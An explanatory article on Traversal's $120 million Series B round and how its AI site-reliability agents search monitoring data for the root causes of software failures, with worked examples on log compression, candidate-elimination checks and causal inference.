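# Traversal's $120 million funding round and its AI agents for software reliability

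## What did Traversal announce, and what does the company do?

Traversal is a New York company that sells AI agents for finding out why large companies' software fails. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. This task is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping software services running and restoring them when they fail. The industry calls such agents "AI SRE". On 3 November 2026, Traversal announced that it had raised $120 million in a Series B round at a valuation of $1 billion.

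The venture capital firms Kleiner Perkins, Khosla Ventures and Redpoint Ventures jointly led the round. Battery Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Amex Ventures, the investment arm of American Express, also invested (Dina, *Traversal raises $120M at $1B valuation for its AI reliability agents*, 2026). Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia were already shareholders.

Start-ups sell new shares in successive rounds. A seed round usually pays for building a first product, a Series A for finding a market, and a Series B for growth once customers are paying. A company's valuation in a round is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. Investors put $120 million into Traversal at a $1 billion valuation. They bought 12 percent of the company if the $1 billion includes the new money, or a little under 11 percent if it does not. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of a company's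 current subscription contracts. Traversal says its ARR grew ninefold during 2026, but Mullick noted in *Traversal raises $120 million at $1 billion valuation* (2026) that its chief executive, Anish Agarwal, did not disclose the amount.

In the title of its funding announcement, listed in its *Newsroom*, Traversal promises to "Close the Outer Loop of the SDLC". SDLC stands for software development life cycle, and its outer loop is roughly everything that happens after a developer finishes writing code, including release, operation and repair. The software directory TrustList summarises the announcement in *Traversal raises $120m Series B for its AI site reliability engineer* and gives the aim as "self-driving production". Production means the live systems that customers use, and self-driving ones would detect, diagnose and eventually fix their own failures with less human work. In the nearer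 term, the money will pay for hiring in research, engineering and commercial roles, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *Traversal raises 120 million for AI site reliability engineering* (2026).

### Earlier funding and the founders

Traversal operated in stealth until June 2025, when it disclosed $48 million from two earlier rounds. Sequoia led the seed round and Kleiner Perkins led the Series A, according to Fortune's *Traversal emerges from stealth with $48 million from Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins* (2025). The company's own post, *Announcing our Seed and Series A from Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins*, and a notice from its law firm, Goodwin (2025), give only the combined $48 million. Amex Ventures added a smaller stake in March 2026. Traversal's press release omitted the amount, but SiliconANGLE put it at $5 million in *American Express partners with and invests in AI operations startup Traversal*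 (2026). The Series B brings the total to the $173 million that Dina reports.

| Made public | Round | Amount | Running total | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Seed and Series A | $48 million | $48 million | Sequoia Capital (led the seed), Kleiner Perkins (led the Series A), NFDG, Hanabi |
| March 2026 | Strategic investment | about $5 million | about $53 million | Amex Ventures |
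| November 2026 | Series B | $120 million | about $173 million | Kleiner Perkins, Redpoint Ventures, Khosla Ventures (co-leads); Sequoia Capital, Battery Ventures, Amex Ventures |

NFDG is the fund of the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Hanabi is another venture firm. Mullick calls Battery an existing investor, which looks like a mistake because Battery is missing from the list of backers in Traversal's *AI Info*, a fact sheet from before the round that the company wrote for chatbots and search engines to read. American Express bought a stake through Amex Ventures in the same month that it began deploying Traversal's product across its own technology, so it praises the product as a customer that also gains if Traversal does well.

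Four people founded the company. Agarwal is a professor of operations research and computer science at Columbia University, with a doctorate from MIT and earlier jobs at Boston Consulting Group, Amazon and Microsoft Research, according to Traversal. He met Raj Agrawal at MIT, according to Columbia Engineering; Agrawal's research included studying how changes in gene networks cause disease. Raaz Dwivedi has a doctorate from Berkeley and is an assistant professor at Cornell Tech, according to New India Abroad's *Cornell professor Raaz Dwivedi co-founds AI startup to improve software reliability*. All three worked on causal machine learning, which uses data to work out cause and effect. The fourth founder, Ahmed Lone, came from the trading firm Citadel Securities. Traversal dates its founding to 2023, but Sequoia Capital gives 2024 on its page about the company.

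Traversal's product has read-only access to a customer's code, release history and the data that the customer's existing monitoring tools collect. It does no monitoring itself. It uses this information to build a map of the customer's systems, which Traversal calls the Production World Model. Agents that Traversal calls the Causal Search Engine test possible causes of a failure against the map, and an engineer receives a probable cause, the evidence for it and a suggested fix. Dina lists Nubank (a Brazilian digital bank), the cloud provider DigitalOcean, PepsiCo and American Express among the customers. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that, according to Traversal, about two-thirds of the product's use now goes beyond finding the causes of failures, into work such as assessing alerts and judging whether a planned release is risky.

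### One failed payment

The terms used in software reliability are easiest to learn by following a single failure. MoveTheNeedle.news outlines one that begins with a payment on a website. The example below adds a made-up retailer and made-up numbers to that outline.

When a shopper presses "Pay", the web page sends a request to a checkout service, which is a separate program on its own servers. Before checkout can confirm the order, it needs replies from an identity service, which checks that the account belongs to the shopper, an inventory service, which checks that the item is in stock, and a payment service, which contacts an outside card processor. The identity and inventory services both read from one shared database. Checkout therefore depends on identity, and identity depends on the database. A map of these dependencies is called a dependency graph. This example has only a few services,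 but a large bank's technology spans thousands of applications, according to SiliconANGLE.

At 14:00 an engineer on the customer-accounts team releases a small change that makes a common database query read an entire table instead of a few rows. The change passed its tests because the test database holds only a few hundred customers, so the query ran quickly there. In production, the query now takes four seconds instead of twenty milliseconds. Nothing has crashed, but checkout abandons any request that takes longer than three seconds and shows the shopper an error. Soon four in ten payments are failing.

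All this time the systems emit data about themselves, which engineers call telemetry. It comes in three main kinds:

- A log is a record of single events. One line in checkout's log reads, in effect, "14:02:11, request to identity service timed out".
- A metric is a measurement over time, such as the percentage of payments that fail each minute. On a chart it climbs from nearly zero to 40.
- A trace is the path of one request through every service that handled it, with the time it spent in each. For a failed payment, the trace shows almost all of the three seconds passing while the identity service waits for the database.

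Companies buy observability tools, such as Datadog and Splunk, to collect and display this data. No single kind of data is enough for a diagnosis. The metric shows that payments are failing and when that started, but not where the fault is. The log identifies the neighbouring service that failed to reply, but that service may itself be waiting on something else. The trace leads to the database but doesn't show why it is slow. To find out why, an engineer needs the list of recent releases. Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, combines metrics, logs, traces and a map of its services in its own automated system, as InfoQ reported in *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026). Even with all four, the system's output is a ranked list of hypotheses about where a failure began.

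An alert is an automatic message sent when a measurement crosses a limit. At 14:06, failed payments cross their limit and an alert rings the phone of the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond at any hour. Other alerts arrive in the same minutes for slow logins, stock levels that won't load and a backlog of unsent confirmation emails. Large enterprises get more than 15,000 alerts a day, or about ten a minute, according to Traversal's fact sheet. Most of them call for no action. When one does, the company has an incident, which is a failure or slowdown in production that needs a response.

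The failed payments, slow logins and missing stock levels are symptoms. The root cause is the fault that started them, here the altered query, and finding it is called root cause analysis (RCA). How far back to trace the cause is partly a choice. A later review might well blame a test database too small to reveal the problem, or a rule that let the change go out without a second reader. During an incident, though, engineers want the earliest fault they can act on in the next few minutes. This choice affects any claim about accuracy. "The database was slow" is correct, and a generous judge would accept it, but the engineer would still have to find out why.

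Remediation is the action that ends the incident. Here, the engineers undo the release. Restarting the checkout service would not end the incident, though it is a natural first step for someone who sees only that service's errors.

Suppose the engineers identify the query at 15:10, the reversal takes effect at 15:20 and payments return to normal at 15:25. The incident has lasted 85 minutes from its start, or 79 from the first alert, and the engineers spent 64 of those minutes searching for the cause. Mean time to resolution (MTTR) is the average of such durations over many incidents. Companies differ on when to start counting and on what the R stands for. Traversal's press release about Amex Ventures uses "recovery". The average can also mislead. If nine incidents last 20 minutes each and a tenth lasts ten hours, MTTR is 78 minutes, which is far from the length of any of them.

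An hour matters because reliability teams work to numerical targets. A sample target on Traversal's website requires 99.9 percent of checkout requests over 28 days to succeed in under 300 milliseconds. If the imaginary retailer handles 50 payments a minute, it handles about two million in that period, and the target allows about 2,000 of them to fail. In the incident above, one careless query caused 20 failures a minute for 85 minutes, or 1,700 in total, which is more than four-fifths of the four-week allowance.

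### How engineers find the fault without AI

Traversal proposes to automate the search for the cause, which took most of the time in that example. When people search by hand, the on-call engineer first checks the dashboards to see which payments and countries are affected and since when. The engineer then looks for what changed just before 14:00. The accounts team's release is listed with thirty others from the same day, and its description doesn't mention payments. So the engineer follows a trace to the identity service and wakes the person on call for it, who finds that the service is healthy but waiting for the database. The database team sees a heavy load but has changed nothing. Someone must now work out which query is responsible, which program sends it and who owns that program. At each step somebody has to test a guess against data, and each new person brought in has to catch up.

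Engineers at Microsoft describe much the same routine in *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an automated troubleshooter for the company's cloud databases. On-call engineers there reason over several kinds of telemetry, run diagnostic queries against multiple data stores and coordinate with other teams. The company has relied on written troubleshooting guides to help them, but *SuperDRI* reports that these take a lot of labour to maintain, go out of date as the systems change and miss the long tail of rare failures. Much of what an investigator needs to know is in senior engineers' heads. The paper is useful support for Traversal's account of the problem because Zhu and colleagues have no stake in Traversal, although they were also building a tool to solve it.

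Monitoring tools can make matters worse. A large company often runs several, bought by different teams, that do not work well together. Agarwal told SiliconANGLE that Splunk gives no insight into data stored in Datadog, or vice versa. In the retailer's case, the checkout errors might be recorded in one product and the database load in another, and the engineer on the phone might have an account for only one of them.

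Passing the problem from team to team is slow, so for a serious incident companies often summon everyone at once to a "war room", which is now usually a video call. They do this because the fault could be anywhere, and each team understands and can log in to only its own part of the system. With 50 people on the call, 50 parts get checked in parallel, though nearly all of those people will find nothing wrong. If the retailer had kept 50 people on a call for the 64 minutes of its search, it would have used about 53 hours of engineers' time to find one query.

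Agarwal described these gatherings to Fortune in 2025 as 50 people in a war room, and to SiliconANGLE in 2026 as "50 or 100 engineers" at the hundred largest American companies. In November he told Forbes about a bank that had assembled thousands when customers could not get into their accounts because of a slow database deep in the bank's systems. These figures come from someone selling a product. SiliconANGLE also reports dozens of engineers from different teams without attributing the figure to him, and nothing in the Microsoft paper contradicts that, but Agarwal is the only source for the thousands. He added that when a similar problem struck the bank months later, Traversal's agents traced it in five minutes. The bank's engineers had already learned that a slow database could lock customers out, so the second search was probably easier.

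Figures for the cost of outages come mostly from companies that sell products to reduce them. New Relic, which makes observability tools, puts the cost of downtime at up to $1.9 million an hour and the median company's downtime from serious outages at about 77 hours a year, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Traversal launches with $48M to tackle site reliability and observability with AI* (2025). Multiplying the two would not give a typical company's annual cost, because the first is a maximum and the second is a median. Traversal's post of the same month gives a lower maximum of $1 million an hour. New Relic also estimates that engineering teams spend 30 percent of their time on disruptions, while the figure in Traversal's post is "up to 30%" of engineers' on-call time, which is much less because most engineers are on call only some of the time.

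## How does Traversal search for the cause of a failure?

The retailer's engineers began searching only after payments started to fail, whereas Traversal does much of its work before anything breaks. It condenses a company's records and keeps its map of the systems up to date, so that both are ready for its agents to search.

Almost all public information about this process comes from Traversal's own marketing pages, technical documentation and founders' talks. The documentation is the most reliable of these, because customers use it to install and run the product and would notice mistakes. In several places, its claims are also weaker than those in the marketing.

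### Collecting the data

Traversal pulls metrics, logs and traces from Datadog, runs read-only searches in Splunk, and connects to more than a dozen other monitoring tools. It reads code from GitHub and GitLab to match failures with recent changes. According to Traversal's *Data privacy*, it also reads tickets, written procedures and the Slack channels that a customer adds it to. If a single code change doesn't provide enough context for an investigation, Traversal can copy the whole repository into a temporary workspace and search it.

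The company calls this design "agentless". Here, "agents" means the small monitoring programs that engineers install on each server, not AI agents. In a 2025 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *From DevOps 'Heart Attacks' to AI-Powered Diagnostics With Traversal's AI Agents*, Agrawal said that large companies did not want another tool that generates more data, so the founders asked only for read access. Two optional programs run inside the customer's network. The Connector opens an encrypted outbound link to Traversal, so the customer does not have to open its firewall to incoming traffic. The Processor condenses logs before they leave the network. Access is read-only by default, though a customer can now grant more.

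Traversal only reads existing data, so gaps in that data limit what it can find. If the retailer's database kept no record of which program sent each query, Traversal could find the slow database but get no further. Agrawal acknowledged this limit in 2025. Using the five-level scale for self-driving cars, he rated the product at level 4 when the cause appears somewhere in the data and level 2 when it does not. At level 2, the agents find useful symptoms, but a person has to take the remaining steps.

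### Does compression lose anything?

Traversal's *Introducing Causal Indexer™* gives the example of a payment service that writes 50,000 log lines an hour, nearly all of them routine confirmations. Companies pay for language models by the token, a fragment of a word. Assuming 40 tokens a line, an hour of this service's logs contains two million tokens, and a real investigation involves many services.

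Traversal therefore groups the lines by pattern. In its example, 49,950 of the 50,000 lines match a known pattern, and Traversal replaces them with the pattern, a count and the usual rate. It keeps the other 50 in full because they are unusual. Keeping 50 lines out of 50,000 gives a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in this example, and Traversal has advertised "1,000 to 1 data compression with zero signal loss" in *Production is too complex to explain, and too critical to fail*. Elsewhere it makes the weaker claim of "zero critical signal loss".

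Lossless compression lets anyone rebuild the exact original from the compressed copy, as a zip file does. Traversal writes that its method "retains all 50,000 lines' worth of information", but the pattern and count in its example do not preserve the time, amount and card number in each of 49,950 confirmations. The claim cannot be literally true unless the method stores a good deal more than the example describes.

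"Signal" may mean only the information that a diagnosis needs, but that depends on the fault, and Traversal has to compress the logs before it knows what the fault will be. Suppose some payments start failing, and every failed payment in the preserved lines used a card from the same bank. To judge whether the bank matters, an investigator must know how many successful payments also used its cards, and those details were in the routine lines. If the bank issues nearly all the cards that the retailer's customers use, the shared bank is not a useful clue. Or suppose confirmations slow from 200 milliseconds to 900 over a morning. Every line still matches the pattern and the count stays the same, so Traversal would notice only if it had also chosen to track confirmation time.

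Traversal rightly objects that sampling, which means keeping a random fraction of the lines, ignores what the lines contain. A random sample of one line in a thousand would miss all 50 of the unusual lines about 95 percent of the time. Grouping lines by pattern is much better at keeping rare events, but a person or program still has to decide in advance what counts as unusual.

The compression ratio also depends on most lines being routine. At the height of the retailer's incident, four in ten payments were failing. If 20,000 of the 50,000 lines are unusual and Traversal keeps them all in full, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1. Traversal could restore the ratio by grouping the failures into patterns too, but it would then discard details of individual failures when an investigator most wants them.

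Traversal claims to compress a petabyte of telemetry of all kinds into a terabyte, but it provides no test or dataset. Other companies claim less. *Compressing Production Telemetry for Agents* (Roy, 2026) reports that Antimetal, a rival of Traversal, fits 10 to 100 times more telemetry into the same space, and one section is titled "Lossy by Design". Elastic's *ES95* describes a new way of storing metrics that cuts the space for timestamps by 92 percent and for decimal numbers by up to 74 percent, or roughly twelvefold and fourfold. Metrics differ from logs, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. Traversal's setup instructions don't confirm its claim either. The Processor accepts only logs, and Traversal measured its speed with "about 40% cluster compression", a term it doesn't define.

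The compression is still reasonable because the original records stay in Splunk or Datadog, where Traversal's agents can go back to them during an investigation. The compressed copy then works like a book's index, which omits nearly everything but is still the fastest way to find the right page. The lost detail does harm when the compressed copy leads the agents to the wrong records, or when the customer has already deleted the originals to save money.

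### The Production World Model

From the compressed data Traversal builds its map, the Production World Model. Traversal's *Introducing Production World Model™* divides the contents into four layers, which would hold the following for the retailer:

- Normal behaviour, for every component and time of day. The common database query usually takes 20 milliseconds. Traversal recalculates these baselines continuously, because a response time that is ordinary on a busy afternoon may be a warning at two in the morning.
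- Dependencies, which Traversal works out from telemetry and code. Checkout relies on the identity service, which relies on the database. Diagrams that engineers draw by hand tend to show the system as it was months ago.
- Recent changes, such as the accounts team's release at 14:00 and the thirty others from that day.
- Staff knowledge, such as the fact that a certain nightly job always slows the database. Traversal gathers some of it from past investigations, and engineers can add more through a feature called the Knowledge Bank.

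In 2025, Agrawal described how the software learned the dependencies. It used language models to identify which logs and labels referred to related things. It also used statistical methods to examine how measurements rose and fell together over time, since ordinary variation can leave traces of cause and effect. The software then practised on its own to learn which paths through the map tended to lead to causes. This took five to ten hours for most customers and up to a day for large ones. Some of the methods came from Agrawal's research on gene networks, with software services in place of genes. But Traversal has read-only access, so it can't switch off a service to see what happens, as a biologist can with a gene, and must wait for the customer's own changes and accidents.

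Traversal says that the map is most accurate during incidents, after recent changes and when a new service misbehaves for the first time. The last claim is hard to accept, because a new service has little history from which to calculate its normal behaviour. The map's accuracy after recent changes depends largely on how quickly it updates. Traversal says that a new dependency appears "in the next update cycle" but doesn't say how long a cycle lasts. The retailer's payments began to fail almost as soon as the release went out. If the map took an hour to register a change, it would not have helped find this one.

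### Why agents that query dashboards are slow

An ordinary AI agent investigates much as a person does. It sends a query to a monitoring tool, reads the result and uses it to choose the next query, so it cannot send all its queries at once. If each round takes six seconds, 100 rounds take ten minutes and 10,000 take almost 17 hours. Monitoring companies also limit how many requests a customer may send in a given time, so a hundred agents using the same tool soon reach the limit.

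Traversal's founders began with this sort of agent. For their first customers, all very small companies, they read through the last hundred incidents in each company's Slack channels and wrote the usual routine into the agent's instructions. This worked well until they tried the system on a past incident at a company with thousands of services. Agarwal told Sequoia's interviewers that its accuracy was zero and stayed there however they changed the instructions. They then removed everything specific to one company and let the agents do far more computation during each incident. *Finding the cause of a production incident in a sea of telemetry*, AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk by Agarwal and his colleague Matthew Schoenbauer, describes the result as swarms of agents making thousands of requests in parallel. Agarwal warned in the talk that a broad search in a simple loop could run for days,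 while an answer is really useful only within two to five minutes.

Traversal's *Introducing Causal Search Engine™* says the system runs about 10,000 analytical tests in the time a standard approach takes to run 100. In the example above, that means running about a hundred tests at once for ten minutes. This is plausible because most of the tests can run against Traversal's own map, where no outside company limits the requests. But Traversal does not define a test. Comparing one service's error rate with its baseline takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second, while asking a language model whether a piece of code could explain a timeout takes seconds. If most of the 10,000 tests are simple comparisons, a hundredfold gain is not very impressive.

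Traversal also differs less clearly from other products than it suggests. According to its documentation, its agents query Datadog, Splunk and similar tools during investigations, so part of their work goes through the same interfaces that other products use.

More tests help only if the cause is somewhere that a shorter search would miss. The retailer had 31 releases that day, so an agent that went straight to the list and ran three tests on each would have needed 93 tests, and would have found the faulty one within the slower method's hundred. A broad search is more useful when the cause is a setting that nobody thought to check, several services away from the symptom and managed by another team.

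### Three checks on one slow database

Traversal's short definition of its *Causal Search Engine™* gives three checks that a possible cause must pass. It must be upstream of the symptom, meaning that trouble can flow from it to where the symptom appears. It must have changed before the symptom began. And the way it would produce the symptom must agree with the evidence. The retailer's incident, with a slow database behind several failing applications, shows how these checks work. The times and the password rule below are also invented.

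| Possible cause of the failed payments | Upstream? | Changed first? | Mechanism fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog of confirmation emails | No, emails follow payments | No, it grew from 14:03 | Not needed |
| Slow replies from the card processor | Yes | No, they began at 14:09 | Not needed |
| New password rule in the identity service | Yes | Yes, at 13:50 | No, traces show the service waiting, not working |
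| Slow database | Yes | Yes, by seconds | Yes, replies take longer than checkout will wait |
| Accounts team's release | Yes, if the map includes load | Yes, at 14:00 | Yes, the new query reads the whole table |

The two remaining candidates, the release and the slow database, are both correct. To choose between them, the engine can treat the slow database as the symptom and repeat the checks. The release explains the slow database, but not the other way around, so the release is the root cause.

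The table leaves out two difficulties. The accounts program uses the database, as the identity and inventory services do, so a plain dependency graph places it downstream of the database. Failures usually travel downstream, from a database to the programs that rely on it, but overload travels the other way. An engine that assumed all failures travel downstream would therefore rule out the accounts program, the true cause, at the first check. Traversal says that its engine also considers "propagation patterns", which may cover this case, but it doesn't explain how.

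The order of events is also hard to establish, because the release, the first slow queries and the first failed payments all fall within a minute or so of 14:00. A metric recorded once a minute is too coarse to show which came first, but logs and traces have finer timestamps that can show it if the servers' clocks agree and compression has kept the times.

MoveTheNeedle.news mentions a harder variant, in which a single configuration change affects both the database and the applications. Suppose a new network setting slows everything, and the slowdown appears in the database a few seconds before it appears in the applications. The database is upstream, it changed first, and its slow replies would explain the timeouts, so it passes all three checks even though it isn't the root cause. The engine can correctly identify the network setting only if that setting is also among its candidates and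 the map links it to both the database and the applications.

### How many false candidates survive?

A large search tests many innocent components, and some of them will pass by luck. Suppose that the engine starts with 10,000 false candidates, and that each check wrongly passes 5 percent of them. (The 5 percent is an illustration, not a figure from Traversal.) If the checks are independent, so that passing one makes a candidate no more likely to pass another, the numbers fall quickly:

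- 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 pass the upstream check
- 500 × 0.05 = 25 also pass the timing check
- 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 also pass the mechanism check

Three rather weak checks have cut 10,000 candidates to about one. This is an impressive result, and the best case for Traversal's approach. But an average of 1.25 false survivors means that at least one would remain in about 71 percent of investigations. A search of only 100 candidates would leave a false survivor about 1 percent of the time, but it would be much more likely to omit the real cause. Even when the search includes the real cause, if each check correctly passes it 95 percent of the time, the engine will discard it in about 14 percent of cases.

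The calculation fails in an outage because the checks are not independent. When the database slows down, everything that relies on it slows down too. The components closest to the failed payments are therefore the most likely to have changed at about the right time, and most of them have a plausible mechanism, because a slow service can always make something else wait. Of the 500 candidates that pass the upstream check, perhaps 60 percent, or 300, now also pass the timing check. If half of those have a plausible mechanism, 150 remain.

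This can happen even if no individual check gets worse. Each could still pass 5 percent of the 10,000 candidates, but many of those would be the same candidates. In the extreme case, all three checks pass the same 500 because they measure the same disturbance, so the last two eliminate nothing, and adding more checks of that disturbance wouldn't help.

Evidence that separates one slow component from another does help. A trace can show that the identity service spent its time waiting while the database spent its time working. If the release went out to half the servers first, an engineer can compare the two halves. Repeating the checks on the remaining candidates can also rule out those that another candidate explains, as with the slow database and the release. All of these methods depend on an accurate map and detailed records. Whether such data can establish causes at all is a question in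 the theory of causal inference. But the usefulness of Traversal's engine depends on how much its checks overlap during real outages, and the company has published nothing about that.

### What the engineer receives

An investigation ends in a report. Traversal's *Understanding results* lists the report's contents as a short statement of the root cause, a confidence level, the evidence, a timeline, an estimate of the damage and suggested next steps. Each piece of evidence links to the original record where available. An engineer at the retailer could open the slow trace in one tool and the altered query in another, and check the reasoning in a few minutes. These links may be the most useful part of the design, since a wrong diagnosis does less harm when it is easy to check.

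In the launch post for the engine, Traversal promises "a single, causally consistent diagnosis" instead of a ranked list. But its short definition describes the engine as "converging on the few that hold up", and Schoenbauer's 2025 talk showed several possible causes, each with its own confidence level. Given the arithmetic above, a short list seems more honest than a single diagnosis.

Traversal's documentation warns that its confidence level reflects how complete the data is, not how certain the conclusion is. It defines high confidence as "Strong correlation patterns" with consistent evidence from several signals, although the company's launch post says "Traversal doesn't correlate". In the network setting example, the logs, metrics and traces could all be complete and all point to the database, so the engineer might see a wrong answer marked "High". Traversal's introduction to its Slack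 app, *Resolve incidents faster, right from Slack*, tells users to validate recommendations before acting, because language models can give inaccurate or incomplete answers.

### Models and methods that Traversal has not disclosed

Traversal does not name the language models it uses. Agarwal said in 2025 that large companies usually had a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic already, and that a start-up with its own model would be stuck in security reviews for about a year. Traversal therefore built its software to work with whichever model the customer supplied, and it still lets customers bring their own provider. The same search may give two customers different results because they use different models.

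The algorithms are also private. According to AI Engineer's account of the talk, Agarwal described an approach but did not disclose an algorithm or a measured guarantee of how much the search covers. He named three ingredients: causal machine learning to separate causes from the failures around them, language models to interpret logs and code, and the swarms of agents to search widely. He did not explain how the software combines them, or which result prevails if the statistics point to one candidate and the language model points to another. This matters most for the mechanism check, because reading code and log messages is a job for a language model. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, so they may pass many more than 5 percent of false candidates.

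### The products

Customers use the search engine through several products. The most direct is Chat with Prod, in which an engineer asks about live systems in ordinary language. As Traversal's *Investigations* explains, an engineer can paste in a ticket or a Slack message, and the software picks out the services and times in it. It then chooses between a quick look and a thorough search. A search for a root cause requires a start date and time, including the time zone, because the timing check counts back from that moment.

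Alert Intelligence was Traversal's first product for handling the thousands of alerts that large companies receive each day. It grouped related alerts, compared them with past behaviour and passed on those that deserved attention. Alert Workers, now in public beta, have replaced it. A Worker is an agent that stays in a Slack or Microsoft Teams channel and acts without being asked. According to Traversal's *Alert Workers*, it investigates each alert and replies with one of three verdicts: "Address Now", "Address Soon" or "Alert Needs Update". The third verdict is for alerts that went off while the system was healthy. The retailer's failed payments would be an "Address Now". A disk warning that goes off every night for no reason would be an "Alert Needs Update", and the Worker would suggest a better threshold if the data supports one.

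When an alert clearly repeats an earlier one, the Worker links to its previous findings instead of investigating again. This saves time and money, but the same symptom can have a different cause. If the database slows down again next month, the accounts team's query may not be the reason. Engineers can guard against this by leaving a standing instruction to run a new investigation for a particular service.

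Incident Workers, which are generally available, join the channel that engineers open when something serious goes wrong. They follow the whole conversation and, according to Traversal's *Workers*, can also read the transcript of a live call if the customer allows it. Traversal designed them to post only when they have a finding worth everyone's attention. Customers can also write a mission for Custom Workers, such as monitoring the rollout of a new release or spotting a recurring fault behind support complaints. A web console lists all the Workers and marks each situation as urgent, in need of attention or stable.

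The last product connects Traversal to coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI applications use outside tools and data. A coding agent can read the retailer's code but has no information about what is happening on the retailer's servers. It sends Traversal a description of the problem and a list of what it can do locally. Traversal runs a first investigation, typically in 30 seconds to two minutes, and sends back findings with specific next steps, such as reading line 142 of a certain file. The coding agent takes those steps and returns the results, Traversal refines its diagnosis, and the exchange continues until they find the cause.

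Traversal says it suggests commands during this exchange and runs none on the engineer's machine. The coding agent decides whether to run them with its own permissions, which may well allow it to make changes.

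## Can cause and effect be established from monitoring data?

Traversal writes in the launch post for its Causal Search Engine that every tool on the market gives engineers correlation but not causation. Two measurements are correlated when one helps predict the other, and one causes the other when changing it would change the other. Traversal adds that its founders' published research on causal reasoning, causal structure and counterfactuals directly informed the engine's design. Outsiders can check part of this, because the founders' papers are public and other researchers have tried causal methods on failing software.

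According to Traversal's short definition of the engine, most of the correlations in an incident are coincidental. These are the easier problem, because more data will reveal that they are coincidences. But during an outage, many things go wrong together because they share a cause, and more data makes their correlation look stronger. Agarwal seems to have meant this when he told the online publication Future Nexus that a promising lead may be a spurious correlation "because something else is wrong in the system".

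### A slow database that causes nothing

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. A variable with arrows to two others is a confounder. It makes them rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

Suppose a configuration change is active in 10 percent of the one-minute intervals in a company's records, because a scheduled job keeps applying and removing it. While it is active, the database is slow with probability 0.9 and the application fails with probability 0.9. At other times each probability is 0.05. Once an engineer knows whether the change is active, the speed of the database gives no further information about the application. The graph therefore has an arrow from the change to the database, another from the change to the application, and none between the database and the application. Over 20,000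 intervals, or about two weeks, the expected counts are:

| | Database slow, application fails | Database slow, application works | Database normal, application fails | Database normal, application works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change active | 1,620 | 180 | 180 | 20 |
| Change inactive | 45 | 855 | 855 | 16,245 |
| Total | 1,665 | 1,035 | 1,035 | 16,265 |

The application fails in 1,665 of the 2,700 intervals when the database is slow, or about 62 percent. It fails only 6 percent of the time when the database is normal, so someone looking at a dashboard would blame the database.

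Now suppose an engineer forces the database to be slow, by adding a delay to every query regardless of the configuration. The slowness no longer gives any clue to whether the change is active, so the application fails at its ordinary overall rate:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, or 13.5 percent

The 62 percent is P(A | D), the probability that the application (A) fails given that someone observes a slow database (D). The 13.5 percent is P(A | do(D)), the probability that it fails when someone makes the database slow. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the "do" to mark this difference, which matters when engineers are trying to fix an outage. If the change is active and they speed up the database, the application still fails in 90 percent of intervals, but the rate drops to 5 percent if they remove the change.

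If the company had recorded when the change was active, it could work this out without an experiment, using a method statisticians call adjusting for a confounder. While the change is active, the application fails in 1,620 of 1,800 intervals with a slow database and in 180 of 200 with a normal one, which is 90 percent either way. While it is inactive, the rate is 5 percent either way. Weighting those two rates by how often the change is active gives 13.5 percent again.

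Without that record, we have only the bottom row of the table. A graph with a single arrow from the database to the application fits that row perfectly. If that graph is correct, forcing the database to be slow would raise the failure rate to 62 percent. Collecting more data about the same two variables would not help anyone choose between the graphs, no matter how long the collection continued.

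Larger systems offer more chances to mistake correlation for causation, because ten variables make 45 pairs and forty make 780. The essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* argues that as a network of causes grows, indirect routes between two variables far outnumber direct ones. The essay presents this as speculation, and its evidence comes mostly from medicine and social science. Software should be easier because people built it and can read its design, although in practice few people at a large bank have read much of it.

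An engineer in an incident also wants to know whether these particular payments would have failed without the change. This is a counterfactual question, narrower than the ones the two probabilities address. In the example, 90 of every 100 intervals with the change active contain a failure, and about five would have contained one anyway. If the change never prevents a failure, it is responsible for about 85 of the 90, or 94 percent. But this calculation requires failure rates from many intervals with the change and many without it.

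### What the founders' papers do

Agarwal, Shah and Shen (2020), in *Synthetic Interventions*, estimate how each of many units, such as customers or countries, would have fared under a treatment it never received. For software, the units could be data centres and the treatment a new release. Suppose that Dublin and Paris have the release and Frankfurt does not. With invented response times, the method works like this:

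1. It looks at a period when all three ran the old version and finds weights that reproduce Frankfurt from the others. On Monday Dublin took 100 milliseconds, Paris 200 and Frankfurt 150. On Tuesday the figures were 120, 160 and 140. Half of Dublin plus half of Paris gives Frankfurt on both days.
2. It applies the same weights to Dublin and Paris after the release. If they now take 180 and 300 milliseconds, Frankfurt would take about 240.
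3. It calculates a margin of error, which grows if the weights fitted the old data badly and shrinks with more measurements after the release.

The estimate for Frankfurt is the sum of w × Y over the data centres that have the release, averaged over time, where w is a data centre's weight and Y is its response time. With many data centres and noisy data, the weights can fit the noise. The method therefore uses principal component regression, which reduces the old data to a few dominant patterns before fitting the weights.

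The procedure is simple, but its validity depends mostly on its assumptions. The paper's model treats each expected outcome as a combination of a few hidden features of the unit, the moment and the treatment. It assumes that the unit's features stay the same under every treatment. In the example, Frankfurt must still behave like an equal mix of Dublin and Paris after the release. A bug that affects only Frankfurt's hardware would violate this assumption. *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) proposes a more flexible model in which the unit's features can change with the treatment.

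The units that received the treatment must also be varied enough for some mixture of them to match the target. *Causal Imputation for Counterfactual SCMs* (2024) explains that this means having enough treated units relative to the number of hidden features. Hidden features can influence which units receive the treatment, which is a strength of the method, but no other unmeasured factor can influence both the treatment and the outcome. Finally, treating one unit must not affect another.

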